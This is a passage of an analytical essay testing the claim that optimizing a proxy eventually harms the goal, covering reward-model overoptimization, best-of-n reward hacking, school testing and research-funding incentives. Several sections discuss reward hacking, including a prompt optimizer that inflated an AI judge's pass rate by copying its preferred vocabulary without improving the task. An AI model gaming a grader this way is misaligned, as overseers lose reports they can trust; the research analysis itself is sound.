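The stopping rule requires the developer to set an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal, which means judging how wrong the proxy could be. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour is too small to rule out a loss on some goal within that limit. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it guards against every goal that the proxy might represent, and most of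 those would have kept improving. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that a decline will be prevented.

Another remedy is to score each answer with an ensemble of reward models, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, note that robust ensembles can reduce the harm. They cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose more guarded title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble offers little protection against errors that its members share, and reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some.

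### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues supplied one. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest value the goal reached as they increased n up to 8,192.

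They conclude that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), so the lower of two limits determines it. In their theoretical model, answer quality is normally distributed, and the best of m random answers lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A KL divergence of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of eᴷ answers, which limits the gain to about √(2K). The data impose a similar limit, because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest.

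Returns on data therefore diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak and log M explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish the two well. The evidence for the square root was clearer with larger reward models. The pattern also held with noisy labels, when about a third of the comparisons were reversed.

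The formula also implies that the value of K at which to stop should rise by the same amount as log M. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula does not give the starting number, which depends partly on how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. Developers still have to find it by measuring the goal.

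Part of their proof also bears on the strong version. Suppose the proxy score for each answer equals its expected quality given all the comparisons, with an average score for answers about which the comparisons provide no information. The expected goal then equals the expected proxy however hard one optimizes, so improving the proxy cannot make the goal worse on average. Gains stall once the information in the comparisons has been used up. On this account, the declines in the experiments come from reward models that are overconfident about unusual answers, rather than from incomplete information itself. Real reward models rarely meet the proof's condition, but the result explains why better training can help where a simple KL penalty does not.

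The experiments still relied on a gold model instead of people. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a language model, but reweighted existing answers to approximate reinforcement learning. They list tests with human preferences and real training as future work.

### Other shapes of curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rise and then a fall in the goal as an inevitable property of best-of-n and similar methods, but its theorem proves less than that. If the goal has a limited range of values, its average under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. The average may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

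With enough samples, best-of-n returns almost only the answers that the proxy ranks highest, so the end of the curve depends on how good those answers are. If they are worse than the original model's average answer, optimization does net harm. If they are better than that average but worse than some lower-ranked answers, the goal declines from its peak but stays above its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' formula, losses eventually grow without limit, so it cannot hold indefinitely for a goal that has a worst possible value.

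A proxy can be accurate for almost all answers and still make results on the goal worse. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with the goal except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, best-of-n began to do worse on the goal at about 50 samples. With 50 samples, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one comes from the faulty 5 per cent, and best-of-n always picks one of those when it is available.

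Choosing less greedily reduced the damage. In *soft best-of-n*, higher-scoring answers are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen, and an adjustable setting controls how strongly the score counts. From around 50 samples onwards, the average goal was about 10 per cent higher with the best setting than under ordinary best-of-n. Finding that setting requires a batch of answers with true scores, from expert judges or a more expensive model. The theorem makes the search easier, because a goal that has risen and begun to fall will not recover with more samples. But stopping early would be a mistake if the goal falls first and rises later. If it falls from the start and never recovers, it is best not to optimize at all.

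Developers can also overoptimize a written prompt, without changing the model or drawing extra samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings, while an AI judge graded the explanations. A revised prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system identified defects with the same precision as before, so the proxy improved while the goal got neither better nor worse. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimization process to delete correct compliance rules from the prompt, and the system lost some of its abilities.

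## Schools, science and markets: the social examples and the remedies

Institutions seldom measure a goal separately from its proxy, so it is usually hard to tell whether progress on the goal has stalled, the goal has declined, or there has been net harm. Schools are a partial exception. Many American children take a high-stakes test, which has consequences for them or their teachers, and a low-stakes test in the same subjects, which has few or none. The high-stakes score is the proxy, and the low-stakes score is a rough check on the goal.

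### Testing in schools

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago became the first large American city to attach serious consequences to test scores. Children in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. If fewer than 15 per cent of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the district put the school on probation, and its staff could lose their jobs. The children also took a state test that carried no such penalties.

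Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared results on the two tests. Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply. By 2000 they were about 0.3 standard deviations above the earlier trend in maths and 0.2 above it in reading, according to his shorter article in Education Next, *High Stakes in Chicago*. Scores in similar Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat. Chicago's scores on the state test also rose, but they had been rising before the policy and mostly rose no faster after it. After allowing for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered them. In the schools that had been doing best, the estimated drop was about 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in maths.

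Across the city, this looks like a stall, since the proxy rose sharply while the goal continued much as before. The drop in the best schools may be a decline, but it is poor evidence for the strong version because those schools were furthest from probation and had the least reason to push the proxy hard.

According to the essay, schools teach children to answer test questions at the expense of the underlying skills. Jacob checked this by comparing answers to identical maths questions before and after the policy. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, and by 1.7 points on harder ones such as estimation and word problems. Teaching apparently narrowed, but the neglected skills still improved a little. Part of the gain came from children trying harder and leaving fewer questions blank.

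The state test is an imperfect check. According to Education Next, it put more weight on problem-solving than the Iowa test did, and before 1996 it arguably mattered more because newspapers published the results. If pupils stopped trying on it once their future depended on the Iowa test, their state scores could have suffered even if they knew as much as before.

No Child Left Behind, the federal law that the essay links to, extended this kind of pressure to the whole country in 2002. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, measured its effects with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes federal test. They found gains in maths among younger children, especially disadvantaged ones, but none in reading. Yet teachers had moved time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, particularly reading. School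 districts also spent nearly $600 more per pupil because of the law, so pressure alone may not explain the gains in maths. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* describes a broader review of 14 studies of earlier state schemes and two of the federal law. The average effect on the federal test was about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th to the 53rd percentile.

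Children could gain slightly on a second test and still be worse off in ways that no test detects. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, therefore followed Texas pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. Texas rated high schools by their pass rates and raised the minimum from 25 per cent in 1995 to 50 per cent in 2000, so successive year groups in the same school faced different amounts of pressure. Pupils whose school was at risk of a "Low-Performing" rating were more likely to complete a four-year degree and earned about 1 per cent more at age 25.

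Pressure on schools to win the higher "Recognized" rating had no overall benefit. The lowest-scoring pupils in those schools completed less education and earned less than similar pupils whose year group was under less pressure, so by that comparison the policy did them net harm. Deming and colleagues found strong signs that the schools had classified weak pupils as needing special education, which removed them from the count. The harm came from manipulating who took the test, which has little in common with overfitting.

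If testing had pushed American schools past the peak, easing the pressure should have helped. The Obama administration began waiving parts of the No Child Left Behind Act in 2011, and Congress replaced it in 2015. Donald (2026), in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*, reports that researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Dartmouth found that maths and reading scores rose for two decades until 2013, then fell. The fall coincided with the retreat from accountability, but also with the spread of social media among children. Mahnken (2026), in *Anatomy of a 'Learning Recession'*, reports that the researchers acknowledge that they lack firm causal evidence. Schwartz (2026), in *The U.S. Is in a 'Learning Recession.' Is NCLB's End to Blame?*, quotes one of them, the economist Thomas Kane, who is confident that accountability contributed to the rise but finds its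 role in the fall harder to determine.

None of this fits the claim that testing made children worse at the tested subjects. Sohl-Dickstein could reply that his law applies only to effective optimization, and that schools never optimized test scores hard enough for learning to start declining. That may be true, but then the example is a prediction about more efficient schools rather than an illustration of what has already happened.

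### Paying for publications

The evidence on cash bonuses for scientists is thinner. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011) reports a study by Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, who analysed submissions to the journal *Science* between 2000 and 2009 under three kinds of incentive:

| Reward for publishing | Change in submissions | Change in publications |
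|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | +46% | no gain, perhaps a slight fall |
| Funding for the department | +24% | no significant gain |
| Promotion, tenure or salary | +12% | +34% |

The bonuses in this study rewarded papers in prestigious journals, whereas the essay's example is a bonus for every publication. They also failed to improve the proxy. Researchers submitted more papers to *Science*, but it published no more of them, so the main harm was probably the extra work for editors and reviewers. The strong version describes what happens when optimization succeeds in improving the proxy, which did not happen here. The countries that commonly paid bonuses, such as China, South Korea and Turkey, may also have put researchers under more pressure in other ways, so the bonuses may not explain the whole difference.

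Australia is a closer match, because its government distributed some university funding according to the raw number of publications. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported in 2003 that Australia's share of papers in a major citation index had grown by 25 per cent in a decade. Over the same period, the citation impact of its papers had fallen from sixth among 11 countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. This became the standard example of researchers responding to a count by writing more papers of lower quality.

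The timing does not fit that reading well. According to Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, the first money under the formula went out in the mid-1990s. The fall in rank had already happened by then, although the gap to ninth place went on widening. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, quotes Butler as citing an "increased culture of evaluation" as well as the formula, and that culture could have affected researchers earlier. A country can also slip in a ranking because others improve, so the figures are not proof that Australian research got worse.

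Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion. They found that Australia's share of publications grew and the quality of its research improved after the new funding began. They conclude that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. Their comparison removes the best-known case for a decline, but it does not prove that the formula caused the improvement.

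### Whether the other examples fit

The essay's remaining examples are harder to test, because Sohl-Dickstein names a bad outcome and asserts its cause without comparing the outcome with anything. Obesity, filter bubbles and manipulative politicians all have several plausible causes. Some of the proxies also seem never to have been chosen to represent the goals he pairs them with. For example, nobody adopted capitalism as a measure of how well resources match society's needs, or the brain's reward pathway as a stand-in for a well-lived life.

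The best reply is that something can function as a proxy even if nobody designed it as one. A company that wants only profit still serves its customers as long as pleasing them is the easiest way to make money, but it may stop when it finds an easier way. Sohl-Dickstein's later example of presidential candidates and electoral votes has the same form. This reply defends the capitalism example in principle but makes it harder to check, because someone now has to decide what the goal was and when progress toward it peaked.

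He concedes in the essay that the world seems to be getting better overall, even though efficiency is rising almost everywhere and he thinks most proxies are imperfect. Both can be true if most institutions have not yet reached the point where further optimization makes the goal worse. But then his list should contain mostly warnings, and he presents several items as damage already done.

### Six remedies

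Sohl-Dickstein suggests six remedies, each based on a technique that reduces overfitting. He offers several proposals for most of them but cites no trial of any.

| Remedy | In machine learning | One proposal for society |
|---|---|---|
| Better proxies | Collect training examples that resemble the cases the model will face | Change laws, incentives and norms to reward what people actually want |
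| Penalties | Penalize large parameters | Charge court fees that rise with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization starts |
| Added noise | Randomly disturb the model's inputs, parameters or internal state | Fill selective places by a weighted lottery |
| Early stopping | Stop when results on held-back data get worse | Suspend trading when share prices become too volatile |
| Less capacity | Use a model too small to overfit | Cap the computation used to train any AI system |
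| More capacity | Use a model large enough to fit the training data without harm elsewhere | Invest in basic research on clean energy |

The main objection to applying remedies for overfitting to social cases is that people, unlike training images, study the rule and look for ways around it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a separate, adversarial type of Goodhart effect, and Campbell had already described how it corrupts the thing being measured. Chicago's teachers put more children into special education and held more back in grades that the promotion rule did not cover, and a remedy for overfitting would have addressed neither practice.

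Economists explain this behaviour with a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom, which Jacob uses, as do Deming and colleagues. In the model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can observe only some of them. Strong rewards draw effort towards the observable tasks. Whether the employer gains depends on what workers do to earn the next bit of reward, which is hard to infer from an overall correlation between proxy and goal. For example, a school can raise its pass rate by teaching more maths, which helps the goal, or by exempting its weakest pupils, which harms it.

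Some of the essay's remedies may work whatever the cause. Weaker rewards reduce the incentive to cheat as well as the incentive to teach narrowly, and an unpredictable rule is harder to exploit than a fixed one. But each proposal has to be checked separately, because several create new ways to cheat.

One proposed remedy is a better proxy. Texas rated each school by its worst result for any large enough group of pupils in any tested subject, which should have protected struggling pupils. Schools close to a higher rating apparently responded by reclassifying those pupils. Evidence that a better proxy improves research is also in dispute. One comparison concluded that Norway got better results by taking the quality of publications into account than Australia did by just counting them. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* replies that the comparison's own data contradict this conclusion.

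A squared court fee penalizes unusually frequent litigants. Suppose the fee is one dollar times the square of the number of lawsuits. An organization that starts 100 lawsuits pays $10,000, but if it sets up ten subsidiaries and each starts ten, they pay a total of 10 × $100, or $1,000. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat related companies as one, and lawyers would then look for the limits of that definition. The essay's suggested ten-person limit on lobbying firms, which reduces capacity rather than imposing a penalty, has the same weakness.

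Another remedy is to add noise to the selection. In the lottery for selective places, a school or employer ranks all the candidates and then draws at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. For k = 10, the first-ranked candidate has a weight of 1/11 and the hundredth 1/110, so the first is ten times as likely to be chosen. Moving up one rank makes little difference. Going from eleventh to tenth raises a candidate's weight from 1/21 to 1/20, a gain of 5 per cent, whereas under a strict limit of ten places it would decide whether the candidate got in. Candidates therefore have less reason to spend months polishing an application, and now and then the lottery picks an unconventional person who turns out to be very good.

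When there are many applicants, the lottery usually passes over the best ones, because the weights fall slowly down the ranking. With 1,000 candidates and one place, the ten best have a combined chance of about 15 per cent, and people ranked below the top hundred have almost half of the total chance. The lottery also rewards volume, since any extra entry has some chance of winning. Researchers offered cash bonuses sent *Science* 46 per cent more papers without publishing more, and a lottery would have rewarded that strategy. A limit on entries and a minimum standard would help with both problems, though candidates would then compete to meet the minimum.

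Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. It depends on a separate measure of the goal that nobody is optimizing, and most institutions have none. Low-stakes tests are the closest thing schools have. Officials could relax the pressure when high-stakes scores rise and low-stakes scores do not. But schools would then have a reason to prepare for the second test too, unless only a few children take it. As Dee and Jacob note, the long-running version of the federal test goes to a small random sample of pupils. Any one school therefore has little to gain from coaching.

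Stopping a market when prices swing is a looser analogy, because volatility is not a measure of how well the market serves society. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. Prices fell far enough to close the market on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Shareholders who fear being locked in have a reason to sell as prices approach such a limit, which makes a halt more likely. Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, so it is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused.

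A cap on training computation is an easily stated limit on an AI system's capacity, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap fixed at 10²⁶ would have allowed most of those models, and it would give developers another reason to find efficient methods. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or limit capabilities directly. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues about gentle optimization is little help here because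 it concerns how hard an agent pursues its proxy, which training computation controls only loosely.

One remedy is more capacity. Making a machine learning model bigger works surprisingly well, and Sohl-Dickstein expects institutions to drift towards the same remedy because it is the easiest option. But he calls it "a terrible idea" to make institutions blindly better at pursuing misaligned goals. One of his own examples is total transparency, with cameras in every building, which he would regard as dystopian. Clean energy is different because it removes a conflict between two things people want, growth and a stable climate.

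Extra resources do not reliably have that effect. A school with more staff could teach both the test and everything else, or it could become better at raising its rating. Chicago gave its probation schools some extra money and closer supervision. Jacob cites a study he did with Lars Lefgren, which compared schools just on either side of the cut-off for probation. The extra help made no difference to reading or maths.
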